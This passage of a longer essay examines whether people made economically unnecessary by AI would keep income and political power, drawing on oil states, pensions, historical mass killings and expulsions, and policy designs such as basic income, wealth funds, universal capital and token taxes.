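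AI income could also differ from oil income in who collects it, which Andersen and Ross's argument suggests would matter. If private companies kept most of the income from AI, governments would be in the position of oil states before the 1970s, and might need their citizens' taxes as well as their support against the companies. Nationalising the industry, or taxing it very heavily, would give rulers the independent income that seems to have done the damage in oil states, even if the aim were to pay for a basic income. The danger is smaller where voters already control the government, as in Norway, but it grows if they are losing that control.

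Oil prices also collapse from time to time, which gives people a chance to gain political rights. When the price fell by about half in 1986, Algeria's government could no longer afford the spending that kept people quiet. Riots broke out in October 1988, and within months a new constitution allowed opposition parties. This lasted until January 1992, when the army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was winning. Income from thousands of different uses of AI might be steadier than income from one commodity, and so give people fewer such chances.

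### People who are paid without working

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the idea that political voice depends on being useful. They do little paid work, yet governments treat them well. Since 2011 the British government has had a policy of raising the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 per cent, but it froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020.

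*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and populations. Pensions are usually explained by the votes of older people, who are numerous and turn out reliably. Voting may matter less than that explanation suggests, or it may affect who gets the money and not how much there is. In China, where the Communist Party has good reason to fear discontent more in the cities than in the countryside, a retired city employee receives a pension of more than 3,000 yuan a month on average, while most old people in the countryside get around 200.

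Another explanation is that pensioners have paid into the system. People think of a pension as something they have earned, even in countries where today's workers pay for it. If this is right, it would protect the first people to lose their jobs to AI. A woman who had worked for twenty years could say that she had helped to build the economy, but her grandchildren could not make that claim if they had never had a job.

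Voters also expect to grow old, so a worker of 30 who supports a generous pension is looking after her parents now and herself later. An accident can also disable anyone, which may be why disabled people, who are fewer and poorer than pensioners, can sometimes defend their benefits. In 2025 the British government judged disability benefits easier to cut than pensions and planned to save about £5 billion a year, mostly by making the main disability benefit harder to claim. More than 120 of its own MPs objected, and it dropped that part of the plan hours before the vote.

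Expecting to need help makes people generous only if those who pay might one day receive it themselves. If nearly everyone were unneeded, the payers would be a small group of owners who did not expect to need help. Almost all voters would know that the payments were in their interest and want them to continue, and they would form an even larger majority than pensioners and their sympathisers do now. Whether the payments continued would then depend on whether the owners had to obey that majority.

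Pensioners have also relied on other people's usefulness. In late 1995 the French government tried to cut the pensions of railway workers and other public employees. Railway workers stopped the trains for about three weeks, and the government gave up that part of its plan. Retired people could not have stopped the trains themselves. People born with severe disabilities have never had any economic leverage, yet rich democracies support them, though often badly. This is the clearest evidence that kindness and family feeling can secure support without such leverage. But people with severe disabilities are a small minority, and supporting them has never required the rich to give up much.

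Of these explanations, votes, kindness and family feeling could survive if hardly anyone were needed. Past contributions would protect one generation, and the expectation of growing old would mostly stop motivating the people who paid.

### When persuasion is cheap

Even a vote that everyone respects may give people little power if someone else can decide what they want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that cannot act without a majority but can pay to change people's minds. In this model, changing a few minds is easy, but each additional one costs more.

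Suppose a policy needs 50 per cent public support and is worth 4 to the elite, and moving public opinion by x percentage points costs 0.04x². If nothing else matters, the elite will pay to move opinion by up to 10 points, which costs 4. It can then get the policy adopted whenever at least 40 per cent of people already agree. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the elite will pay to move opinion by up to 20 points, and only 30 per cent of people need to agree at the start.

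The elite in the model does not know what it will want next year, so it prefers to keep the public split close to fifty-fifty, where a small push can swing the majority either way. Cheaper persuasion lets it reach that split faster. If two opposed elites take turns in power, an even split also makes it easy for the rival to win the public back. Each elite then has some reason to push opinion further toward its own side, so that the other would have to spend more to reverse it. Competition could therefore make the public more united or more divided, and in either case voters do not get what they would have chosen if left alone.

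Kunievsky assumes that persuasion works and asks what elites would do with it. Evidence is growing that AI is persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often say they have changed their minds without acting any differently.

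Persuading people is harder in elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate was that contacting voters in a general election had no effect on whom they chose. Most voters already knew which party they preferred, heard from both sides and could ignore the canvasser. An AI that outperforms a canvasser may therefore still have little effect. It would be more likely to persuade people on questions they have not thought about, or if no rival was arguing back, as in the Apex AI story.

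Political persuasion is already cheap compared with the benefits that voters defend. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $16 billion on the American federal elections of 2024, roughly 1 per cent of what Social Security, the public pension system, pays out in a year. If campaign spending could easily persuade people to give up their pensions, somebody would have had good reason to try. In 2005 George W. Bush tried to move part of the system into private accounts and toured the country for months promoting the idea. Public support fell as he campaigned, and Congress never voted on his plan.

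Bush faced organised opponents, and his listeners knew what their cheques were worth. People who lived entirely on a payment from the owners of AI would notice a sudden cut just as quickly. But it might be much easier to persuade them to accept a payment that grew more slowly than rents, or a change in who appointed the judges.

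## What rulers have done with people they did not need

Landlords and governments have often had no use for some of the people under their control. They have supported some of these people and moved, neglected or sometimes killed others. No whole population, however, has ever lost both its usefulness and its influence.

### The Scottish Highlands

In 1803 Highland landlords were trying to stop their tenants from emigrating. Within about 25 years, some were paying them to go, in large part because the price of kelp, the seaweed ash that tenants made for them, had fallen.

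People on the western coasts and islands cut, dried and burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash used to make soap and glass. War with France made barilla, a rival ash from Spain, scarce and expensive. At its peak, kelp sold for £20 to £22 a ton, according to figures on Tiree Genealogy, and on some islands it brought in far more than all other rents. A ton of kelp took about twenty tons of wet seaweed, so landlords needed many workers. They paid them a small part of the price, and often divided farms into crofts too small to live on, so that tenants had to work on the shore.

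Between 1801 and 1803, about 5,400 Highlanders sailed for America. Landlords pressed for a law against overcrowded ships, and in June 1803 Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which limited passenger numbers and set minimum rations. The fare to Canada rose from £3 or £4 to £10 or more, which few tenants could pay. The Highland Society, whose members included many landowners, claimed credit for the Act, according to the Earl of Selkirk in Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*. Emigrant ships were often dreadful, and Selkirk accepted that the Society meant well. But in another chapter on Electric Scotland, he wrote that many gentlemen with kelp shores had an immediate interest in keeping wages down. Selkirk was recruiting Highlanders for a settlement in Canada, so he had an interest too.

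Landowners evicted even people they needed. In the same years the Sutherland estate moved thousands of tenants out of inland glens to make room for sheep. It resettled many of them on the coast, where it expected them to fish and find other work.

Kelp lost its value after the war. Barilla imports resumed, and when the government cut the duty on them in the 1820s, kelp fell to £8 10s a ton. Chemists could also make soda cheaply from common salt. In 1826 the owner of Rum paid for about 300 people, nearly the whole population, to sail to Nova Scotia, and leased the island for sheep farming. After blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, landlords and a charity helped about 16,000 people emigrate within a decade. John Gordon of Cluny sent about 1,700 people from his islands to Quebec in 1851. Witnesses described constables hunting down those who hid, and many of the emigrants arrived with nothing.

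The landlords had changed too, which makes the case a weaker test of whether the tenants' usefulness mattered. The journalist and geologist Hugh Miller wrote that old Highland families disappeared from the landowning class when the kelp industry failed. Gordon was one of the new owners and had no ties to his tenants. But some families kept their land and still changed their policy. The dukes of Argyll had divided Tiree into crofts during the kelp years, and by the late 1840s they were helping people leave it.

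Few Highlanders starved in the potato famine, although their landlords wanted fewer people. In Ireland, about a million people died. Fewer than 200,000 Highlanders were at risk, in a country rich enough to feed them. Churches raised money, officials pressed landlords to provide food, and several landlords spent heavily to do so. Landlords could also get rid of people by sending them to the colonies, which wanted settlers, and a passage cost less than a few years of relief. If machines did the work everywhere, no other country would have the same reason to take people in.

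The crofters who stayed were no more valuable to their landlords in the 1880s than in 1851. But they withheld rents and occupied land, and the government sent marines to Skye. Many of them gained the vote in 1884 and elected their own members of Parliament. In 1886 Parliament gave crofters fair rents and protection from eviction.

### When killing or expelling people pays

The owner of Rum gained from removing people because the island earned more without them. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) applies similar reasoning to governments that kill or expel part of their own population. In its model, two groups compete for control of a state, and the winners can remove members of the losing group. The state's income comes from taxes on people's work and from a resource such as oil, and the resource income does not depend on the size of the population.

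The winners cannot keep everything. Fear of another revolt, democratic principles or foreign pressure forces them to give the losers a minimum share, which depends on how many losers there are. If they remove m people, the revenue they keep is

[1 − λ(n − m)/(N − m)] × [T(N − m) + E]

N is the total population, n is the number of losers, T is the tax each person pays and E is the resource income. The number λ sets how fairly the winners must treat the losers, from 0, where the losers get nothing, to 1, where they get as much per head as everyone else.

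Suppose there are 60 winners and 40 losers, each person pays 1 unit of tax, and λ is 0.8. The table gives the revenue the winners keep.

| Resource income | Remove nobody | Remove 20 losers | Remove all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 64 | 60 |
| 30 | 88.4 | 88 | 90 |
| 100 | 136 | 144 | 160 |

Without oil income, the winners only lose taxpayers by killing people. With 100 units of oil income, they gain 8 units by killing 20 people and another 16 by killing the next 20. Because each further death benefits them more than the last, in the model they kill either on a large scale or not at all. With 30 units of oil income, they do not gain by killing 20 people but do gain by killing all 40. A believable threat to intervene after 20 deaths would therefore prevent the killing in this case, whereas with 100 units it would only halve the number of deaths.

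Productive people are safer. If everyone paid 2 units of tax, the winners with 30 units of oil income would keep 156.4 units by removing nobody, but only 150 by removing all 40 people.

The model also predicts that pressure for fair treatment can be dangerous. If λ were 0.4, winners with 100 units of oil income would keep the most, 168, by removing nobody, so the losers would be poor but alive. A related paper, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, concludes that outsiders must consider a country's economy and social divisions when judging a threat of intervention or minimum standards for defeated minorities.

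If machines did all the work, people would pay almost no tax, and the winners in the model would gain by removing anyone with a claim on the machines' income. They would gain nothing by removing people without a claim, although those people might starve anyway. In the model, then, a guaranteed share of output meant to protect people would give the winners a motive to remove them. This result assumes that the winners have complete control and no scruples. Esteban and colleagues count lost production as the only cost of killing. They say that adding other costs would not change their main conclusions, but a large enough cost would make killing unprofitable in every row of the table.

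They tested the model on countries from 1960 to 2007. Those that produced more oil relative to national income were more likely to suffer mass killings, after allowing for civil war, income, democracy and killings in the previous year. Among ethnic minorities between 1996 and 2000, each extra percentage point of a group's territory that lay over oil or gas raised the odds of a massacre by about 3 per cent. The journal version, *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015), again found that resources such as oil, gas and diamonds mattered.

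The evidence on productivity is weaker. Economically disadvantaged minorities were more often victims, and the researchers treated disadvantage as a sign of low productivity. But discrimination could also explain this pattern, because it makes people poor and a government that discriminates against a group may be more willing to kill its members. The evidence for the prediction about fairness was mixed. Recent moves towards democracy were associated with more refugees but not clearly with mass killing.

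### Killing people who seem dangerous

Researchers who study war attribute mass killing more to rulers' fear than to money. In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They found that mass killing was much more likely when a government was fighting guerrillas, especially if the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime. Guerrillas rely on villagers for food, shelter and information, so an army that cannot find the fighters may attack the villagers instead.

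In the early 1980s the Guatemalan army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages that it suspected of helping guerrillas. It killed villagers even though the country's coffee, cotton and sugar estates relied on Maya from the highlands to bring in the harvest.

In *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, Hoeffler (2016) surveyed the statistical research and found that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars. Resource income and fear can both contribute to the same atrocity. Esteban and colleagues present Darfur as an example of their theory, because Sudan was becoming an important oil producer and its government faced pressure to share power. But rebels in Darfur had destroyed military aircraft at El Fasher in April 2003, shortly before the worst killing began.

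The findings on guerrilla war are partly reassuring for people who might become both useless and harmless. They also support Frase's view that an elite would kill the poor mostly out of fear. But Valentino and his colleagues studied only wars, so their findings don't show how often governments at peace kill people who pose no threat. Rulers also invent threats. Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of supposed enemies in 1937 and 1938, when no armed rebellion was under way.

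### The Nazi killing of disabled people

The Nazi programme later known as Aktion T4 is the clearest case of a modern state killing people partly because it considered them useless. In October 1939 Hitler authorised selected doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. Institutions had to report what work each patient did and how much it was worth. Maike Rotzoll, Gerrit Hohendorf and colleagues studied about 3,000 files of murdered patients and found that a poor assessment of someone's ability to work was a major factor in who was killed.

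Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff at six centres gassed 70,273 people, by the programme's own count. An internal report put the savings from their deaths at about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. The annual saving was less than 0.1 per cent of German national income, so the state could easily have continued to support them. School textbooks had nevertheless included exercises in which pupils worked out how many homes the country could build for the price of an asylum.

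Families became suspicious when they received urns of ashes and implausible death certificates. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody who grew old would be safe, nor would soldiers who came home disabled. Three weeks later Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to this decision, because the programme had reached its original target of about 70,000 deaths.

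Public anger may have ended the gassing of patients, but it did not save most of the people the regime wanted dead. The killing of disabled children never stopped. Doctors and nurses also kept killing adults, by starving them or giving them overdoses in ordinary hospitals, where outsiders were less likely to notice. Across Europe, the Nazis and their helpers killed between 200,000 and 300,000 disabled people by the end of the war. Many T4 staff later ran death camps in occupied Poland.

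T4 had causes besides cost, since other countries supported disabled people at similar expense without killing them. Nazi doctors believed that people with hereditary illnesses damaged the race, and the regime had already sterilised several hundred thousand people. Sweden and many American states sterilised tens of thousands on similar grounds, which was a form of elimination without killing. The economic argument prevailed in Germany because officials already despised disabled people and the dictatorship could silence most objectors.

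### Oil money for citizens and for others

Kuwait, like Oman, has shared its oil wealth with its citizens far more than Equatorial Guinea has. Kuwait's national income was about $18,000 per person in 2000, and Equatorial Guinea reached a similar level around 2012. In those years, about one child in eighty in Kuwait died before the age of five, compared with about one in ten in Equatorial Guinea, and life expectancy was nearly twenty years longer in Kuwait.

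Before it had oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants, whose duties provided part of its income. In 1938 the merchants demanded a share in government. When oil money arrived, the rulers bought the merchants' acceptance and extended free schools, hospitals and state jobs to other citizens. The constitution of 1962 added an elected parliament. The rulers could also easily afford to support citizens, because there were few of them and the oil income was enormous. President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, took power in a coup in 1979 and relied on his relatives and a Moroccan bodyguard, neither of whom had much reason to want good village clinics.

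Equatorial Guinea also fits badly with the idea that resource money leads to mass killing. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, killed tens of thousands of people or drove them into exile in the 1970s, when the country had no oil income. After oil income began, the government mostly neglected its people instead.

In Kuwait, citizenship and presumed loyalty mattered more than usefulness. About two-thirds of the country's residents are not citizens. Some 400,000 Palestinians lived there in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. When Iraq invaded that year, the Palestinian leadership sided with Iraq, and after the war Kuwait expelled most of the Palestinians or refused to let them back. The state continued to employ most working Kuwaitis, often in jobs with little to do.

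Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, known as Bidoon. They supplied much of the army's rank and file before Iraq's 1990 invasion, and afterwards the government dismissed most of these soldiers. It has generally let the Bidoon stay in the country, but denies them citizenship and restricts their access to schools and jobs.

Good health figures in the Gulf partly reflect who is allowed to live there. Nearly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreign. Most arrive young and healthy, and those who become too old or ill to work usually go home to countries such as Nepal or Bangladesh, where their families support them.

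Governments can also turn citizens into outsiders. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament, and the government has since taken citizenship from more than 40,000 people. Many were women who had given up another nationality after marrying Kuwaitis. The government promised that these women could keep many of their benefits, but it could now choose to withdraw benefits they had been entitled to as citizens.

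### Who protected surplus people in Asia

Poor countries without Gulf wealth have had to decide what to do with far more people. The anthropologist Tania Li studied villagers in Asia who had lost their land and could not find factory work. In *To Make Live or Let Die* (2009), she argued that they were not a reserve army in Marx's sense, because nobody expected to need their labour later. Her page *Surplus Populations* gives the example of highlanders in Sulawesi, Indonesia, who gain nothing from new manufacturing jobs in China. Li asked who would act to keep such people alive, and why.

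Li contrasted India with Indonesia. In 2001 Indian campaigners went to the Supreme Court because people were going hungry while the government held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. The court ordered schools to serve cooked lunches, and a 2005 law promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. Politicians wanted the votes of the rural poor, and campaigners could use the courts and the press. In Indonesia, the army and its allies had killed at least 500,000 people in 1965 and 1966, including many members of peasant unions that had demanded land. Li argued that the massacre left later generations of landless villagers with little protection because it destroyed the organisations that might have defended them.

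Her comparison explains why India had stronger legal promises, but not which country's poor lived better. Indian officials often failed to honour those promises, and in the mid-2000s about 43 per cent of Indian children under five were underweight, compared with less than 20 per cent in Indonesia. President Suharto, who came to power after the massacre, spent oil money on rice farming, clinics and tens of thousands of village schools. He wanted to prevent hunger and unrest from reviving communism in the countryside, so Indonesians benefited even though they had little influence.

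### Comparing the costs

Controllers rarely add up costs before deciding how to treat people, but comparing the costs can show which changes would matter most. The numbers below are invented and give each cost as a percentage of the controllers' yearly income. "Ignore" means abandonment, and "later danger" includes any claim people might later make on land or income.

| Cost to the controllers | Support | Ignore | Kill |
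|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the policy | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Resistance at the time | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Later danger | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Outside pressure | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Moral cost | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| **Total** | **7** | **10** | **30** |

Moral cost is the income the controllers would give up to avoid doing something they think is wrong. It is the most uncertain row, because many people would refuse to kill however much income they lost, while a fanatic might not give up any income to avoid killing.

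| Change | Support | Ignore | Kill | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 30 | Support |
| Automated police remove resistance | 7 | 6 | 25 | Ignore |
| Automated police, and support costs half as much | 4 | 6 | 25 | Support |
| Automated police, and the controllers have no scruples | 7 | 3 | 5 | Ignore |
| Automated police, no scruples and no outside pressure | 7 | 2 | 1 | Kill |

With these values, automating the police shifts the ruler's choice from support to neglect, and halving the cost of support shifts it back. Killing becomes the least burdensome option only after resistance, conscience and outside pressure have all gone, and then only because people left alive might still cause trouble. If the police could also remove that later danger, neglect would place no burden on the ruler and killing would have no purpose.

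Fear can have the opposite effect. Suppose the controllers see a group as a deadly enemy and no longer think it wrong to harm its members, and the later danger is 15 if they support the group and 20 if they ignore it. With the other costs at their original values, supporting the group would cost 21, ignoring it 25 and killing its members 10. This situation resembles a war against guerrillas more than a society whose members have only lost their jobs.

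Moral objections, outside pressure and resistance can all deter rulers from harming people they do not need, but these deterrents are not independent. Propaganda can weaken moral objections, as it did before the Nazi T4 killings, and secrecy can reduce both outside pressure and resistance. T4 needed doctors, nurses and drivers, any of whom could have refused to take part or told others about it. Machines might weaken moral objections further by replacing such people. But officials can abandon people without this kind of help, by letting payments fall behind prices.

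## Would protections set up in advance hold?

People are in the best position to demand guarantees while the powerful still depend on their cooperation. Suppose a general strike would reduce industrial output by 60 per cent this year but by only 10 per cent in twenty years. The owners of industry would concede a great deal to avoid a strike now, but very little in twenty years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could well become autocratic by then, and suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project so that no single country dominates.

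The need for guarantees is hardest to see in those same years, when wages may still be rising. An early agreement also has to last, so owners who sign it when a strike would cost them 60 per cent must still honour it when a strike would cost them 10. The best test of any proposal is therefore what would happen if the controllers no longer wanted to honour it.

Research on public opinion suggests that people who face automation want more help from the state, though not necessarily in new forms. In *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda used surveys from 17 European countries and found that people with routine jobs favoured redistribution more than others did. The difference was larger among the better paid, who had more to lose. Clau Dermont and David Weisstanner (2020) found no link between automation risk and support for a basic income. In *No Rage Against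 the Machines*, Baobao Zhang told Americans in experiments how automation threatened jobs, but this did not change which policies they wanted.

These studies mostly concern older machines, which replaced factory workers and clerks. AI threatens many well-paid jobs, so if the pattern Thewissen and Rueda found holds, demand for redistribution could grow quickly. But people who fear for their incomes may well ask for payments, which are the easiest protection to withdraw.

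### Income or control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that would produce most income. A universal basic income gives them little, because their influence comes through voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares on everyone's behalf, also gives the state a shareholder's votes, and its dividends keep coming if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares and receives the dividends directly.

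Owning shares does not always bring much control. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta's shares but has about 60 per cent of the votes, so he could refuse a larger dividend even if every other shareholder wanted one. If a government gave everybody shares in companies like this, the income from those shares would depend on one person's decisions.

The most radical option on Trammell and Ho's list is universal capital with "kill switches". Each citizen would own a valuable piece of equipment with a device that could shut it down or destroy it. People could then halt production much as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho accept that the risks would be immense if governments did this badly, and include the idea mainly to show how far control could go. Blackmailers could also exploit the switches, for example to wreck a power station.

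The switches would also become less effective over time unless new machines had them. Suppose every machine has a switch today, but the controllers build all later machines without one. If the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year, those with switches will make up only about 6 per cent of the stock after fifteen years, even if none wears out.

A government could also share out computing power. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, to use, sell or give away. A single grant of chips would lose half its value in three and a half years if AI equipment loses 18 per cent of its value each year, as *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes. A lasting right would have to be a share of whatever computing power exists at the time, and people would usually have to use it through somebody else's data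 centre.

| Design | What people get | How the controllers could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | Cut the payment or let it fall behind prices |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services, plus some say through the state | Change the rules on spending, or seize the assets |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends and shareholders' votes | Withhold dividends, issue more shares to themselves, or ignore the owners' rights |
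| Rights to computing power | Use of AI, or money from selling that use | Refuse access to the data centres |
| Capital with kill switches | Dividends and the power to stop some production | Disable the switches or build machines without them |

The controllers could get around any of these protections, but getting around the later ones would generally take more visible action. A finance minister can let a payment lose value by doing nothing, while disabling a million switches would take engineers and might provoke the switches' owners to use them first.

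Trammell and Ho also warn against too much fatalism, since rich countries already support many old and disabled people. They think taxpayers can sustain this support because each person's taxes help fund the courts that make the others pay. If one rich person cheats, the others in effect act against him. That works as long as no group of taxpayers can stop paying and get away with it, but a few owners with their own armed machines might be able to.

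### Which taxes would reach the money

A government needs revenue to pay a basic income. In 2026, several American politicians and business people proposed taxing AI use. Language models process text in short fragments called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez of Oxford University argued for taxing tokens in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026). If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10 per cent, the AI company owes 10 cents.

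The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, wherever the data centre was. Kenya or Peru could therefore tax the use of an American model. Cloud companies would check the token counts, because an AI company could misreport them. If they could not verify a count, they would apply a standard rate based on average use or, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside.

A percentage tax avoids one problem with a fixed charge per token. Wossnig reports a critic's estimate that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too small to matter. But Irwin, Wu and Barez would exempt sales from one business to another, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would then pay no token tax on that AI. Since firms are the ones replacing workers, the exemption would leave much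 of the money untaxed unless another tax applied later.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to fade for a different reason. Nearly all income in their model eventually goes to the owners of hardware, so a tax on software use would draw on only a tiny share of income. They favour either universal capital or a basic income funded by a capital tax and tied to capital income, so that payments grow as fast as the owners' wealth.

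Universal capital and a capital tax are not quite equivalent. If a government taxed away all income from capital and divided it equally, everyone would have the same income as if they owned equal shares. But a small group would still own the machines, and they would have reason to hide profits, move them abroad and lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their income. If everyone owned the machines, people would not depend on a tax surviving that pressure.

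AI taxes play a much larger role in Wossnig's simulation, which follows 2,000 households over 600 periods as robots and AI take over most tasks. In the version meant to resemble Britain, a foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that AI and skilled workers produce together. The fee comes to about 13 per cent of national output. Firms can deduct it from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax reaches almost none of it.

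| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The foreign company uses its fees to buy the country's assets, so the taxes matter as much for ownership as for revenue. Wossnig assumes in these runs that the company cannot spend the money on British goods and take them home, which exaggerates how many assets it buys. But the runs also keep the fee at a constant share of AI-related production, and it could reach a quarter of output or more if AI companies gained more pricing power as people came to depend on them.

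If residents own the AI, as in the United States, the money stays in the country but goes to people who already own shares. The Gini score for wealth is then 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership. An annual wealth tax of 5 per cent lowers it to about 0.54, but the same tax would not reach a foreign owner.

Growiec and colleagues disagree with Wossnig because they make different guesses about the AI market. Wossnig assumes that whoever owns the best model can keep charging far more than it costs to run, although he acknowledges that the leading developers were still losing money. Goldstein and Salib's evidence that rivals catch up within months supports Growiec and colleagues. Nobody knows yet who is right, so relying on one narrow AI tax would be risky for a government. A broad tax on capital income, combined with a levy on fees sent abroad, would lose less revenue if the profits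 turned up somewhere unexpected.

None of these taxes gives citizens leverage over the government that collects them. Irwin, Wu and Barez want countries to adopt token taxes before automation removes governments' reasons to care about their citizens. Passing the tax early would secure the revenue, but a later government could spend it on drones. A tax on AI could even produce the kind of state that Drago and Laine fear, one that has plenty of money and so has little need for its people.

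### Norway and Alaska

Norway set up its oil fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund invests entirely abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return, now about 3 per cent a year. The money helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions, and no Norwegian has a personal claim on it.

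Most of these protections are political. Parliament could change the spending rule by an ordinary majority. The rule allows governments to spend more in bad years, and they have done so. Norwegian governments have kept to the rule because no party has wanted to be known for raiding the fund, and that restraint depends on voters being able to punish a party that does.

The fund also depends on governments that Norwegians do not elect. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Norway is an ally and has little to fear at present, but the freeze shows how quickly the countries where assets are held can make them useless to their owner. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly out of concern that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology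 companies. This reluctance to sell suggests that owning the shares gives Norway little control over those companies.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a fund whose capital nobody may spend. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend directly from its earnings. A formula in ordinary law set the amount.

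By 2016 low oil prices had left Alaska with a large budget deficit, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's Permanent Fund dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of more than $2,000. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend was ordinary public spending, which legislators must approve every year and the governor may veto. The constitution protected the fund's capital but did not guarantee anyone a payment from it.

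Alaska could have taxed income instead of cutting dividends, but its senate rejected a bill to bring back an income tax in 2017, and the state still has none. Cutting everyone's dividend by $1,000 took $4,000 from a family of four whether its income was $20,000 or $400,000, so the cut took far less from the rich than an income tax might have. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators refused to pay them. By 2025 the dividend had fallen to $1,000, little more than a quarter of what the old formula would have produced.

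Alaskans liked the dividend from the state's Permanent Fund, and they kept their votes, courts and jobs throughout. The state still halved the dividend in one afternoon to use the money for something else. The fund's capital, which the state constitution protects, grew to more than $80 billion. Constitutional protection therefore seems worth having, as long as it also covers the payment. But it worked in Alaska because officials obeyed the court, and they might not have if the court had depended on them for its safety.

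### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried giving people capital instead of income. From October 1992 the government offered each of its roughly 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, few had any experience of shares, and many sold their vouchers for a few dollars. Others handed them to investment funds, many of which were frauds or disappeared.

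Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own firm on favourable terms, and managers often acquired the workers' shares later. Then in 1995 the government borrowed money from a few banks and gave them stakes in some of the largest companies as security. The banks ran the auctions for these stakes and kept rivals out. The government never repaid the loans. Khodorkovsky's bank gained 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos in this way for $159 million.

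Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate universal capital, since its effect on inequality would otherwise collapse. Such a rule would have stopped desperate Russians from selling their vouchers to speculators. It would not have stopped the auctions of 1995, because the state still owned those shares. It also would not have protected small shareholders from the people running their companies. In the late 1990s Yukos bought oil from its subsidiaries at far below the market price, so the profits went to Yukos, and the subsidiaries' other shareholders got almost nothing even if they kept their shares.

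A 1971 settlement in Alaska is a closer test of shares that people cannot sell. Congress settled Native Alaskans' land claims by giving 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations that Native Alaskans would own. Each eligible person then alive received shares but could not sell them for twenty years. Before that period ended, Congress extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and shareholders have generally kept it. Ownership has stayed with Native families, but people born after 1971 received shares only if they inherited them or existing shareholders voted to issue more. The designers of a universal scheme would also have to decide whether people born after it began would receive shares.

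An earlier ban on selling land failed because the government removed it. From 1887, Congress divided many Native American reservations into family plots, which the owners could not sell for 25 years. A 1906 law let officials end that protection early for anyone they judged competent. Owners could then sell their land but also had to pay tax on it, and many families sold it or lost it over unpaid taxes. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, though most of the loss was land that the government declared surplus and opened to settlers.

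Inalienable shares can protect people from losing their stake through poverty, bad advice or clever buyers. They offer much less protection against a government that wants to take the property itself, or managers who can redirect the profits.

### Would property last?

In all these cases, the owners, managers and officials were human. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge considers a world where AI does nearly all the work and people live on what their capital earns. He accepts that this is possible, and perhaps close to the best outcome for people, but doubts that ownership alone would keep them in charge.

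History gives some reason to agree with him. The Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their titles and estates for generations while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, took over the government and the army. Despite all he owned, the last king had no means of stopping one of these officials, Pepin, from sending him to a monastery and taking the crown in 751.

Millions of pensioners own shares that they could not manage themselves. Their fund managers do not usually steal the money, because they would face courts and police that they do not control. Ownership would be much less secure if the same AI systems ran the companies, advised the judges and directed the police.

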